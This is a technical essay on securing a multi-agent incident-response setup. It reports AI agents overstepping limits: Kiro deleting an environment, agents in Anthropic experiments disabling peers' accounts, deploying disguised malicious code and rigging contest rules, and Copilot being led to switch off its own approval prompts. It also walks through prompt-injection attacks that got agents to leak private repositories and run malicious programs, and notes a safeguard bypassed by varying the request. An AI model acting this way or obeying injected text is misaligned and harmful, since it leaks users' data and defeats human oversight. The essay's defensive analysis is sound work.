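| Reading logs, metrics and settings | Automatic | *Read-Only Is a Trust Level, Not a Feeling*, with full logging; Papapanagiotou; Microsoft |
| Drafting a ticket or pull request | Allowed, with the author recorded and a reviewer assigned | *Read-Only Is a Trust Level, Not a Feeling* |
| Changing production | A person approves | *Read-Only Is a Trust Level, Not a Feeling*; Papapanagiotou; Microsoft, in Review mode |
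| Deleting resources | Refused | Microsoft, always; *Read-Only Is a Trust Level, Not a Feeling*, in production unless the team has declared an incident |

For production changes, Permit.io's sample policy requires approval from the incident commander or the service's owner, a login confirmed within the last 15 minutes, and a change ticket. Papapanagiotou asks for a preview of the effect, a reason, a link to a ticket and a person's confirmation. The shop would benefit from using both, because the preview shows effects that aren't obvious from the command itself, and Permit.io's policy does more to establish who is approving.

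Refusing deletions outright is sensible because an approver can't undo a mistaken deletion. GeekWire reported that, according to people quoted in the *Financial Times*, engineers let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make changes and it decided to delete and recreate an entire environment.

The tiers work only if the software puts each action in the right one. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. It applies prohibitions first, then automatic permissions, and sends everything else to a person. When Yan had a language model sort tools by their descriptions, it let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. An incident team uses few enough tools to sort them by hand.

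Permit.io and Microsoft disagree about whether an agent should be able to use the broader permissions of the person delegating work to it. Under Permit.io's rule, an agent restricted to diagnosis stays restricted, even if the engineer using it could restart every server. Azure's fallback temporarily lifts that restriction. Permit.io's rule is safer, and the shop loses little by following it because the engineer restarts the servers anyway. A team that wants the fallback can reduce the risk by having its on-call engineers approve from a separate account that can only restart the checkout servers.

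## Search agents with broad access

The shop's search agent changes nothing, so it submits no proposals for the engineer to approve. But it can read more than the other agents, and it is the only one that can contact websites it chooses while working.

The search agent needs broad access because a service can fail for reasons outside its own code. If the shop's 14:00 release had been harmless, the cause might have been a change by the team that issues discount codes, a lower database limit that a colleague announced in a chat thread, or an outage reported on the payment company's status page. An agent limited to the checkout repository would miss all of these.

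### Breadth, sensitivity and outside requests

"Broad access" can mean access to many sources, access to sensitive sources or permission to send requests outside the company, and a team can set each of these separately. An agent that reads the manuals of a thousand open-source packages has many sources but nothing worth stealing. If an agent reads only the salary file, an outsider can steal the data through it only if the agent can send data out and the outsider has a way to influence it. Each additional source gives the outsider another place to plant text that could influence the agent.

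Internal sources can also contain an attacker's text. After the test in which Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials, Anthropic's staff shared the working attack prompt in Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the team added a marker string to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt. The shop's records of past incidents could contain attack text for the same reason.

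### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three properties that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who writes some of the untrusted content may be able to use prompt injection to make the agent read private data and send it out.

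Willison lists more than a dozen products in which people have found such leaks. The vendors quickly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. A team that combines tools from different sources, as MCP encourages, has no vendor to do this for it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers harm other than theft. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta argues, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

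- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (stored data or settings) or communicate externally.

A new session starts with an empty context window. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule has a precedent in Google's Chromium browser project. According to Willison (2025), Chromium's programmers have had a guideline in *Chromium Docs* since 2019 to combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

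The shop's permissions can be checked against both rules. The table splits the search agent into three versions to show where the problem starts.

| Agent | Untrusted text | Private data or sensitive systems | Changes or outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry agent | Yes, in the logs | Yes, customer data in the logs | No |
| Code agent | Possibly, repeated in its task | Yes, the source code | Its own branch; a person merges |
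| Coordinator | Possibly, repeated in reports | Yes, the reports | The incident document and the staff's chat channel |
| Search agent, internal sources only | Possibly, in old records | Yes | No |
| Search agent, web only | Yes | Only what its task contains | Yes, web requests |
| Search agent, both | Yes | Yes | Yes, web requests |

Only the last version fails Willison's test. Either kind of search is acceptable alone, but an agent with both can read an attacker's web page, look up private information and send it out, all without anyone's approval.

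Meta's rule is harder to apply to the code agent and the coordinator, because both change something. In Meta's own example, an email assistant lacks property C if it can write only to trusted recipients or if a person checks each draft. By that standard, the code agent lacks C as long as it can push only to the shop's own private repository, and the coordinator lacks it as long as only staff read what it posts. But the coordinator can also give the search agent a task that sends data out, and checking each agent separately will miss this.

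### The GitHub MCP demonstration

In May 2025, a few weeks before Willison's post, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the whole combination in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). A user has a public repository and several private ones, and has connected Claude Desktop to GitHub's widely used MCP server. An attacker opens an issue in the public repository, as anyone may. The user then asks the agent to look at the open issues. The agent reads the attacker's text, fetches information from the private repositories and puts it in a new pull request in the public one, where anyone can read it. The pull request exposed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

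Each permission looked reasonable alone. A maintainer needs to read bug reports from strangers, and an assistant that can't open its user's private code is much less useful. Opening a pull request in a public repository publishes its contents, but it can seem safe because the code doesn't change until somebody merges it. Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works through the user's own account, so the agent got access to the private repositories through the connection, without anyone having to decide to grant it.

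By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow tool calls. The leak didn't come from a bug in the server, and the safety training of Claude 4 Opus, then a very new model, didn't prevent it.

Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session and sells software that can enforce this. The limit would have stopped the demonstration, but the shop's search agent could hardly work under it, because it has to open another repository to find a cause in another team's code. A better rule for incident work would stop an agent from writing anywhere public once it has read something private.

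### What GitHub has changed since

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning what agents send to public repositories through its hosted MCP server. If the scan finds a secret, GitHub blocks the call by default, though most users can override the block. GitHub's documentation gives tokens, keys and credentials as examples of secrets. A salary or a plan to move abroad is not that kind of information, so the scan would probably have missed the demonstration's leak.

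In December, GitHub (2025) added two protections against the attacker's text. The server now removes hidden text by default, as Copilot cloud agent does, but it doesn't remove requests written in plain view. An optional "lockdown mode" withholds issues and comments that people without push access post in public repositories. This would have stopped the demonstration, because the agent would have received an error instead of the attacker's issue. But an agent can't sort the public's bug reports in this mode, and GitHub lists that job as one for which a team may turn lockdown off.

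GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) describes a flaw in lockdown mode. In one version, a server shared by several people used the first user's credentials for every user's lockdown checks.

A similar leak appeared in July 2026 in GitHub's newer system for running agents in pipelines, even though that system keeps secrets out of the agent's container. The security firm Noma Labs called it GitLost. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes an agent that read each issue when someone assigned it and replied with a comment. The agent could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, the researchers wrote an issue that looked like a request from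 a sales manager, and the agent then copied files from private repositories into a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but the researchers got past them by varying the request.

GitHub had warned in March that a hijacked agent could hide secrets in public issues, pull requests and comments. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to the workflow's configuration. That seems fair, since an agent that answers public issues rarely needs to read private code. Accounts of GitHub's response differ. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that the company had not documented the problem, while Forkast reports that it updated its documentation to describe the risky configuration but issued no security advisory.

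GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes one setting that limits which repositories an agent may read and another that limits whose content reaches it. The filter can only narrow the access the agent's token already gives. By default, it admits only content that meets GitHub's "approved" level in public repositories, but it allows all repositories if the team doesn't list any. For a search agent, the repository list is the more dependable limit because it applies no matter who wrote the content.

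### How a search sends data out

Looking something up on the web can disclose more than the words of a query, because the website receives the full address the agent requests, including anything the agent has added to it. The site's owner can record this address even if the page doesn't exist. Willison notes that loading an image, or offering a link for a person to click, can send data out in the same way. A network rule that permits downloads and blocks uploads therefore doesn't prevent a search agent from disclosing data.

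The search agent can leak data even without an attacker. If it pastes a whole log line into a search engine to look up an error message, it may also send a customer's email address and the name of an internal server. An attacker may get the agent to send something much more valuable to a site the attacker owns. The shop might not notice, because Anthropic found that once injected text has steered an agent into leaking data, the log records only a successful, authorised call.

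### Separating internal from external search

The most direct remedy is two search agents. The internal one reads repositories, documents and past incidents but can't reach the web. The external one reads the web and has no access to anything internal. More generally, AWS's *Agentic security* recommends designing systems so that no single component combines all three of Willison's properties.

Meta describes a research assistant similar to the external agent. It may visit any web address, but its browser runs in a sandbox without the user's logins, and it has limited access to private information beyond the initial prompt. That prompt is the weak point in separating the internal and external agents, because if the coordinator pastes the internal agent's findings into the external agent's task, the private data reaches an agent with access to the open web.

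Splitting permissions between agents achieves little if one agent can freely direct the other, as a 2025 case shows. Willison's collection *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack by the security company PromptArmor on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A poisoned web page led the main agent to gather credentials and code from the user's project and send them out through a browser subagent. The main agent had access to the private data and also decided which pages the subagent visited.

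The shop therefore needs ordinary software between the two searches. It could accept only a product name, a version number and an error code from the supplier's published list, so a customer's address or a password would be unlikely to get through. The external agent could then look up known faults in that version of the database driver. Anything more detailed would need approval from the engineer, who can judge a one-line question faster than a code change. The external agent's answer may still contain text written by an attacker, which the coordinator will read.

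Meta also allows a single agent to switch once, from web access to internal access, if it loses outside communication before it opens internal systems. This works when the agent can start with the payment company's status page. If the clue comes from internal systems, as it did with the checkout's connection timeouts, the shop would have to start a new session for the web search.

### Fetching only from approved addresses

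Much of the outside information needed during an incident is on a few known pages, such as the status pages of the payment company and the cloud provider. A program can restrict the search agent to a list of complete addresses. The agent then reveals little more than which page it opened and when. A list of approved domains is much weaker, as the Cowork leak showed, and it also lets the agent write the rest of the address.

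Meta suggests a looser version for a travel assistant, which may follow URLs from trusted sources but not URLs it has built itself. This lets the agent reach pages that nobody listed in advance. However, an attacker who can get a link into a trusted source's results can still lead the agent to a hostile page.

The shop could also have ordinary software copy the status pages into the internal search every minute. The internal agent could then check them without sending outside requests, although it would still be reading text that somebody else wrote. None of this helps if the only description of a fault is in a stranger's forum post.

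### Filtering by the requesting user's rights

A search agent also needs limits on what it can find inside the company. The AWS and SANS guidance in Help Net Security is to apply the user's permissions during the search and to filter the results before they enter the model's context window. The filtering has to happen first because a model can leak anything in its context. If a person can't open a record in the normal application, an agent working for that person shouldn't be able to either.

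AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows how to build this for a company whose sales and finance staff use the same agent:

1. An employee logs in and receives a signed token that names the employee's department.
2. The agent sends the token to AWS, which checks the signature and returns a credential tied to that department. It expires after 15 minutes.
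3. The agent queries the database with this credential.
4. AWS refuses any query for another department's records.

The agent's own role has no access to the database. An attacker who controls the model can make it send a request for finance records on behalf of a salesperson, but the request fails.

The same design is weaker for document search, because the agent's code adds the department filter and AWS's access policies can't check that the filter is present. A bug in that code could expose every department's documents, so AWS suggests separate document collections for companies that need stricter isolation.

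In incident response, unlike in the sales example, an alert starts the shop's agents, so at first there is no requesting user. Using the on-call engineer's rights would filter out very little, because the engineer can read everything the agents can. The shop would do better to create a separate search identity that can read code, technical documents and incident records but not contracts, staff files or customer data.

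Filtering by user also wouldn't have prevented the GitHub MCP leak, because the user was allowed to read the private repositories. Filtering stops an agent from showing people data they aren't allowed to see and limits how much it can leak, but the agent can still send an outsider data that its user is allowed to see.

### Are the rules too coarse?

Both rules sort agents by three yes-or-no properties, but an agent with only two of them can still do damage. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised Meta's rule for covering changes to state, which the trifecta leaves out, as well as theft. Willison soon objected, and repeated in an online discussion (simonw, 2025), that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change state as "safe", although it can do harm without private data. Willison wrote that making an exception for that pair would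 spoil the rule's simplicity.

One of the rule's authors replied that property B includes every sensitive system, not only private data, so an agent without B can only make changes that don't matter much, such as those in a sandbox. The author accepted the criticism of the label, which Meta changed to "lower risk". Meta meant the rule as a minimum and warns in its article that an agent can satisfy it and still make mistakes, hold excessive privileges or give misleading answers. The shop's internal search agent satisfies the rule but could still mislead the engineer if somebody had tampered with an old incident record.

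The reply is convincing, but it makes the rule less simple, because a team now has to decide which systems are sensitive. The case for keeping such a coarse rule is that the alternatives have a poor record against determined attackers. Willison's post also discusses *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Human attackers in a competition with 500 participants defeated all 12. Models have become much more resistant since then, but a team can't check that resistance in a permission table, as it can check web access.

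The more serious complaint for incident response may be that the rules are too strict. Meta admits that they fit badly when an agent works in the background and waiting for a person is disruptive, as during an outage at three in the morning. The shop can reduce the problem by letting status-page checks and fixed-form web searches run without approval. Only unusual web searches would then have to wait for the engineer, and the internal search could continue in the meantime.

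## What a compromised agent can do through its peers

The shop gives each agent a narrow set of permissions in the hope that an attacker who takes over one agent gets that set and nothing more. This hope rests on three premises:

1. An agent's credentials limit what it can do directly.
2. Taking over one agent doesn't give the attacker another agent's credentials.
3. The agent's peers won't do for it what it can't do itself.

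If all three premises hold, the damage stays within the compromised agent's own permissions. An attacker who controlled the telemetry agent could read the checkout logs and write false reports but couldn't change the code or the servers. A team can ensure the first premise by choosing credentials well, and the second by giving its agents separate environments and no rights over one another. The third is much harder to ensure because it depends on how language models respond to messages from other language models.

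### How an agent goes wrong

An agent is compromised when its output or actions serve an attacker, but attackers differ in how much control they have over it. An attacker who only misleads the agent, as in LogJack and the study by Pasquini and colleagues, plants text and must hope the model acts on it.

An attacker who steals the telemetry agent's token can query the logs from another machine, without going through a model that might refuse. But the attacker can't use that token to reach the other agents unless it also allows sending messages to the coordinator.

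A malicious tool receives whatever the agent passes to it and can return a different answer each time, so the attacker can tailor false answers to the current incident.

A model can also do harm without an attacker, by misjudging its task or pursuing it too single-mindedly. A filter for injected text is useless in that case. If all four of the shop's agents run on the same model, they may also misbehave in the same way at the same time. One of the best arguments for permissions is that they work regardless of the cause. The monitoring system blocks the telemetry agent from silencing an alert whether the request was prompted by an attacker, a bad tool or the model's own mistake.

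### Keeping credentials apart

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tested the first and third premises in the same system. Six agents analysed financial documents, and the researchers tried 14 kinds of attack on them, 50 times each. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its role, for example by skipping a compliance check or passing on corrupted results.

When a gateway outside the models limited each agent to the tools of its role, no attack got an agent to use any other tool. But injections that travelled in messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time with or without the gateway. That figure is probably too high for a current system, because the models date from 2024 and the rate given for each attack is the highest among three models.

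The second premise fails when agents share something that one of them can change. Willison (2025) describes how an injection could make GitHub Copilot edit its own settings to switch off its approval prompts. Makers of coding agents have since stopped their products from changing their own settings, but two agents in one environment may still be able to change each other's. A misled agent could remove a peer's restrictions, and the peer could then remove the misled agent's. At Cline, a shared cache similarly connected a public-facing agent to a job with publishing rights. The shop's separate sandboxes prevent this as long as no agent can write a file that another agent loads as its configuration.

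### Agents with administrator rights over one another

An agent can interfere with a peer by cancelling the peer's credential, without having to obtain it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents did this. In each run, three instances of the same model worked on separate virtual machines, and each had to rewrite a program on a fourth machine in a different programming language. The agents had administrator rights on the fourth machine and didn't know about one another at first.

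Although nobody attacked the agents, every model that Anthropic tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept killing competing processes, and deployed malicious code disguised as a peer's work.

Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model and sorted them by how the conflict ended. It labeled an episode "force" if one agent locked the others out and "passivity" if all but one gave up. The rest ended in a truce or were never resolved.

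Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some an agent had first locked out its peers and later restored their access. Users didn't always get what they had asked for, even when there was a truce. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and in one of these the losers abandoned their assignments. The winner had looked for contest rules that seemed neutral but favoured its own language.

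Separate machines and accounts gave the agents little protection, because each account could disable the others. An incident team takes the same risk if it gives its agents administrator rights on shared servers. A compromised agent could begin by locking out the peer or engineer who might notice it. The remedy is to deny every agent the right to change anyone's access, as AWS's ready-made policy for agent actions largely does.

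The experiment provides little evidence of how often incident agents would work against each other. Anthropic gave its agents contradictory orders and no coordinator, while the shop's agents work on one task and none has administrator rights. A closer parallel to the experiment would be two teams responding to the same outage, with one team's agent adding checkout servers while the other's shuts them down to protect an overloaded database.

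### When peers do the work

Tests of the third premise began with the idea that text could spread between agents like a virus. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that an injected prompt can copy itself from agent to agent, even if the agents don't share all their messages. The attacker needs no access to the channels between them, because a compromised agent passes the text on through its ordinary output (*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, 2026).

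*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) reports that Lee and Tiwari's attacks led GPT-4o systems to harmful actions more than 80% of the time. The paper's own attack doesn't need to copy itself. A user asks a team of agents to open a web page or file, and the content imitates an error message saying that the file will open only if someone runs it as a program. The agent that reads the file reports the error, and the coordinator tells a different agent to run the program, which gives the attacker control of the computer.

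The researchers tested this on three widely used frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with four models from OpenAI and Google. They repeated each variant ten times. In the main web attack, the agents ran the malicious program in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. Older kinds of injection succeeded in 0% to 1% of attempts.

GPT-4o never ran such a program when a user asked for it directly. In the AutoGen teams, it did so in 58% to 73% of attempts when the request came through a web page and a peer. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it. The code-running agent then ran it.

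AutoGen's default team had separate agents for browsing, reading files, writing code and running it, but the agent that ran code would run whatever it received. The browsing agent couldn't run code itself, but it could ask this peer to do so. An incident team is especially exposed to this kind of attack because its coordinator is supposed to act on the error messages that its telemetry agent reports.

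*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested only the last step. Every model in the study ran a malicious program when a peer agent requested it, and the results suggest that models checked requests from other agents less carefully than requests from people.

Companies have already deployed agents that can recruit one another. In November, The Hacker News (2025) reported a weakness in the default configuration of agents from ServiceNow, which makes software for managing incident tickets. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's. The user's ticket contained instructions for any agent that read it, including a suggestion to seek help from other agents. When an administrator had an agent categorise the ticket, that agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied a confidential ticket into the attacker's. In other tests, Costello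 got agents to send data out by email and to make an attacker an administrator.

The two agents had different tools, but both ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the task, so their permissions weren't really separate. By default, ServiceNow also grouped agents into teams and let them discover one another. Its protection against prompt injection was on throughout the demonstration. ServiceNow told Costello that the agents had behaved as intended and updated its documentation. Costello gives no success rate, and AppOmni sells software that monitors such agents, but the demonstration needed only a ticket and default settings. AppOmni recommends requiring human confirmation for powerful tools and putting agents with different duties in separate teams.

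### One injection, two agents with different tools

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested the third premise with permissions closer to the shop's. An orchestrator passes staff members' questions to a database agent and can have a notification agent send emails. The database agent can't send email, and the notification agent can't query the database. The database agent can read the private table of employee data only if the person asking has the right to see it.

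An attacker without permission to read employees' social security numbers can still plant text in a public table, entered as a department's name. When someone with more rights asks an ordinary question, the database agent reads the text, fetches every employee's number and tells the orchestrator to have the list emailed to an outside address, and the notification agent sends it.

The researchers ran this 3,000 times for each of five models, with different attacks, questions and database sizes. They counted an attack as successful only if the right data reached the right address. GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers about once in 4 to 9 questions, and GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked them once in 500 questions in one of six settings and never in the others, and Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked them. Even one leak in 500 questions is too many, because a company with 100 employees could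 ask that many within a week.

Neither working agent could have stolen the data alone. The database agent had access to private data and untrusted text but had no way to send anything out until the orchestrator provided one, so on its own it would have passed both Willison's test and Meta's.

The researchers also tried to make the database agent copy the private data into the public table, an attack it could carry out alone. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every such attack when users spoke to the database agent directly. With an orchestrator in between, the attack succeeded about once in every 78 to 500 questions. GPT-4.1 also became easier to attack, while Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly harder. How well a model resists attacks when it works alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will behave in a team.

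### Networks of agents and newer models

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) tested a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, some running GPT-5-class models, each worked for a person. In one test, a single message asked an agent to send back its owner's private wallet data and forward the instructions to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each gave up its owner's data. It then kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their limits on tool use.

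Each agent could read only its own owner's wallet, so the attacker had to get every agent to cooperate, and succeeded. The shop's layout makes such a chain harder to start because the three specialist agents can message only the coordinator.

In another test, an attacker asked one agent to find out about a second agent's setup. The first agent rewrote this terse request as a friendly questionnaire, and the second agent answered with its owner's medical schedule and emergency contact. The messages after the first showed no trace of the attacker. A coordinator that rewrites a poisoned report in its own words could likewise hide the text's origin from the code agent.

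Microsoft Research notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to injection in an earlier marketplace experiment, while GPT-5 struggled in the network. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison doesn't prove that the network caused the difference.

Newer models seem to be getting better at doubting their peers. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four peers, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The agent could detect the liar because the peers' reports overlapped. The shop's coordinator has less to compare, because only the telemetry agent reads the logs. Narrow permissions have this side effect whenever only one agent can see a source, because no peer can contradict its account.

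### Reach as a graph

An agent's reach is easier to see in a drawing than in a table of permissions. Triedman and colleagues define a multi-agent system as a directed graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow for each connection. To show reach, the graph also needs points for people and effects. An arrow then means "can send something to" or "can change":

```text
telemetry agent  →  coordinator
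search agent     →  coordinator, outside websites
code agent       →  coordinator, pull request
pull request     →  automated tests, engineer
coordinator      →  telemetry agent, search agent, code agent, engineer
engineer         →  main code, live system
```

An agent's reach is every effect you can get to by following the arrows from it. The telemetry agent has no permission to change anything, but a path leads from it through the coordinator and the engineer to the live system. Another leads through the search agent to outside websites.

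In this graph, every agent can reach every effect, because each can send messages to the coordinator and the coordinator can send messages to everyone. Separate permissions have made the paths longer, so an attack has to get past several agents or people, but they haven't reduced what any agent can reach. To put an effect out of an agent's reach, the shop has to remove an arrow or restrict one to harmless content, as the fixed form for web searches does.

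How much the longer paths help depends on how often each step fails. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a poisoned log always misleads the telemetry agent and that the coordinator passes the false claim on half the time. When the code agent receives the claim, it writes the harmful fix in 30% of cases, and the engineer misses the fault in 10% of reviews. The probability of a harmful merge is then:

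1 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.015

That is 1.5% per attempt, which looks reassuring. But an attacker who can cause errors on a public website can try again. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.015)²⁰ ≈ 0.26

The result depends heavily on the share of faults the engineer misses. If the engineer missed about 81% of them, as participants did in the small study by Ryu, Chung and colleagues, the figures would rise to about 12% per attempt and 92% over 20 attempts.

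### Correlated failure

The calculation assumes that the code agent resists 70% of the false claims that get past the coordinator. That rate may be far too optimistic if the shop measured it by testing the code agent alone. Suppose that both agents run on the same model and that any claim that convinces the coordinator also convinces the code agent. The code agent's judgement then adds no protection. Its probability of accepting such a claim rises from 0.3 to 1, and the probability of a harmful merge rises to 0.05 per attempt, or about 64% over 20 attempts.

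Real agents probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Anthropic found many signs that instances of one model make the same choices. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch the same name. In an experiment with a shared job queue, the agents flooded the queue with requests, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million jobs. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in practice because they will have different information. In the shop, for example, the code agent sees source code that the coordinator doesn't, and that code may contradict the false diagnosis.

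Using different models for different agents doesn't always prevent this. Naik and colleagues combined their most robust model, Claude Sonnet 4, with their weakest, GPT-4.1 mini. With the weak model as orchestrator and the strong one in the agents below it, the attack never succeeded in four of six settings and needed at least 84 questions on average in the other two. With the roles reversed, it succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 questions, compared with once in every 4 to 9 when every agent used the weak model. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction so that its purpose was no longer obvious, and Claude Sonnet 4 received only the paraphrase. This suggests that the shop should use its most resistant model for the telemetry and search agents, which read outsiders' text.

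A peer with better evidence won't reliably correct a mistake either. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice to make. The facts they shared pointed to the wrong answer, and facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. If only the search agent had found the old incident record that explained the shop's leak, the group might still have accepted the false diagnosis.

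Correlation between attempts has the opposite effect. Suppose the engineer's 10% means that one engineer in ten never recognises this particular fault and the others always do. Twenty attempts against a randomly chosen engineer would then succeed just under 10% of the time, instead of 26%, because repeating the attack doesn't help against someone who always catches it. An attacker who varies the false fix each time would do better. To measure these effects, the shop needs to put poisoned logs through the whole chain and count how many harmful fixes come out, because testing each agent separately can't reveal them.

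### Checking the action instead of the message

A check that doesn't use a model can't share a model's mistakes. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested such a check in a chain of four agents. A supervisor assigns a task, a researcher gathers information, a validator approves or rejects the action, and an executor carries it out on a database. The 60 tasks included 24 that the executor should never perform.

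To make sure the review failed, the researchers replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals. Without further checks, the executor carried out every unsafe action. They then added two checks in ordinary software: a signed, single-use token tied to the task, and a policy listing which actions the executor may perform on which data. With both checks in place, the executor carried out none of the unsafe actions, even though the validator was still compromised.

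The researchers also tested each check alone against an attacker who had the signing key. The token gave no protection, and the policy alone gave as much as both checks together. A signature proves who approved an action but not that the approval was justified. A misled coordinator in the shop would put a valid signature on its false instructions.

The perfect score warrants some caution. The main policy used the same labels that the researchers used for grading, so it could hardly fail. A second policy, written without the labels, did equally well, but the same team wrote it. The study also used only one model.

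A second attack used a forged approval planted in a document. It never led to an unsafe action, even without the extra checks, but it made the validator so strict that it blocked 59% of the legitimate tasks. An attacker who can't get a harmful change into the shop's code might still delay the repair this way.

The shop already has a policy check of this kind for merging: the code host blocks any merge from the code agent, even if a peer has approved it. Such a check can stop actions that are always forbidden, but not the harmful fix in the example above, because writing a fix, opening a pull request and merging it after the engineer's approval are all permitted. To stop that fix, the check would have to detect whether the code is harmful, which the engineer has to judge in the review.

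## What agents pass to each other: messages, reports and shared memory

The shop's code agent has no credential for the logs, but text that a customer typed into the discount box can still reach it. The telemetry agent may quote a log line containing that text in its report, and the coordinator may copy the line into the code agent's task. Credentials control which systems an agent can use but not what other agents write to it, so a team has to restrict the messages separately.

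### One finding in three formats

Suppose the telemetry agent finds that errors began at 14:05, that requests are waiting for a database connection, and that rejected discount codes came before the timeouts. It can describe this in prose, fill in a form, or send a reference to its log query so the receiver can run it itself.

| Format | Example | What an attacker can still put in | What the receiver loses |
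|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | "Errors began at 14:05. Requests wait for a connection, often after a rejected code." | Anything, including a false cause and a harmful remedy | Only what the sender left out |
| Fixed form | Service: checkout. Window: 14:05–14:10. Errors: 1,840. Suspected commit: 7f3a9c2 | False values, such as the wrong commit | The link with rejected codes, and any doubts the sender had |
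| Reference | Log query 318 | A misleading choice of query, plus all the text in the logs it returns | The sender's interpretation |

The form drops the clue that explained this outage, so the code agent would have to find the leak by reading the commit. The shop could add a field for what came before the errors, with a short list of permitted values such as "rejected input" or "slow query". A free-text notes field would let the attacker's text back in. Ordinary software can also check some of the values by counting the errors itself and confirming that the suspected commit went live before they began, but it can't confirm that the commit caused them.

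A reference prevents the sender from misquoting the logs, but the receiver then reads the attacker's text directly unless something like AIOpsShield has cleaned it. To follow the reference, the code agent would also need access to telemetry, which the shop has deliberately withheld. References are more useful to the engineer, whose screen can show the original log lines next to the agent's summary. A reasonable arrangement is to send the code agent the form and the engineer the prose with a reference.

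### Design patterns that limit what a message can do

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose six patterns based on the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern gives up some flexibility.

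The map-reduce pattern suits the search through old incident records. A separate model with no harmful tools reads each record and returns only "similar" or "not similar", and ordinary software collects the matches. A poisoned record can cause the model reading it to return "similar", but it can't affect how the models judge other records. The coordinator receives no explanation of why a record matched.

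In the plan-then-execute pattern, the coordinator fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any logs. If the list is "query the logs, list recent commits, post a report", text planted by an attacker can't add a server restart, but it can change the report's contents. Steps that look harmless can also be dangerous in combination. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an attacker using an assistant that may only find and move files to copy sensitive files to a public network drive.

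For coding agents, the safest design in the paper places a second model between the agent and any outside documentation. This model has no tools and converts the documentation into a strict description of the available functions, for example with names limited to 30 characters. An injection is unlikely to survive the conversion, but the explanations and examples that programmers rely on will probably be lost too. The shop's code agent could read about the database driver this way and still read the shop's own code in full.

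### CaMeL on the checkout incident

The most general of the patterns has a model write a complete program for the task before it reads any untrusted data. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, works this way. It uses two models. The planner writes the program but never sees untrusted data, and the quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools. For the checkout incident, a simplified program might look like this:

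```python
logs = query_logs("checkout", "14:00", "14:10")
finding = quarantined_model("When did errors begin, and at which step?",
                            logs, Finding)
commits = list_commits("checkout", since="13:30")
suspect = quarantined_model("Which commit changed that step?",
                            [finding, commits], CommitId)
post_report("incident-channel", finding, suspect)
```

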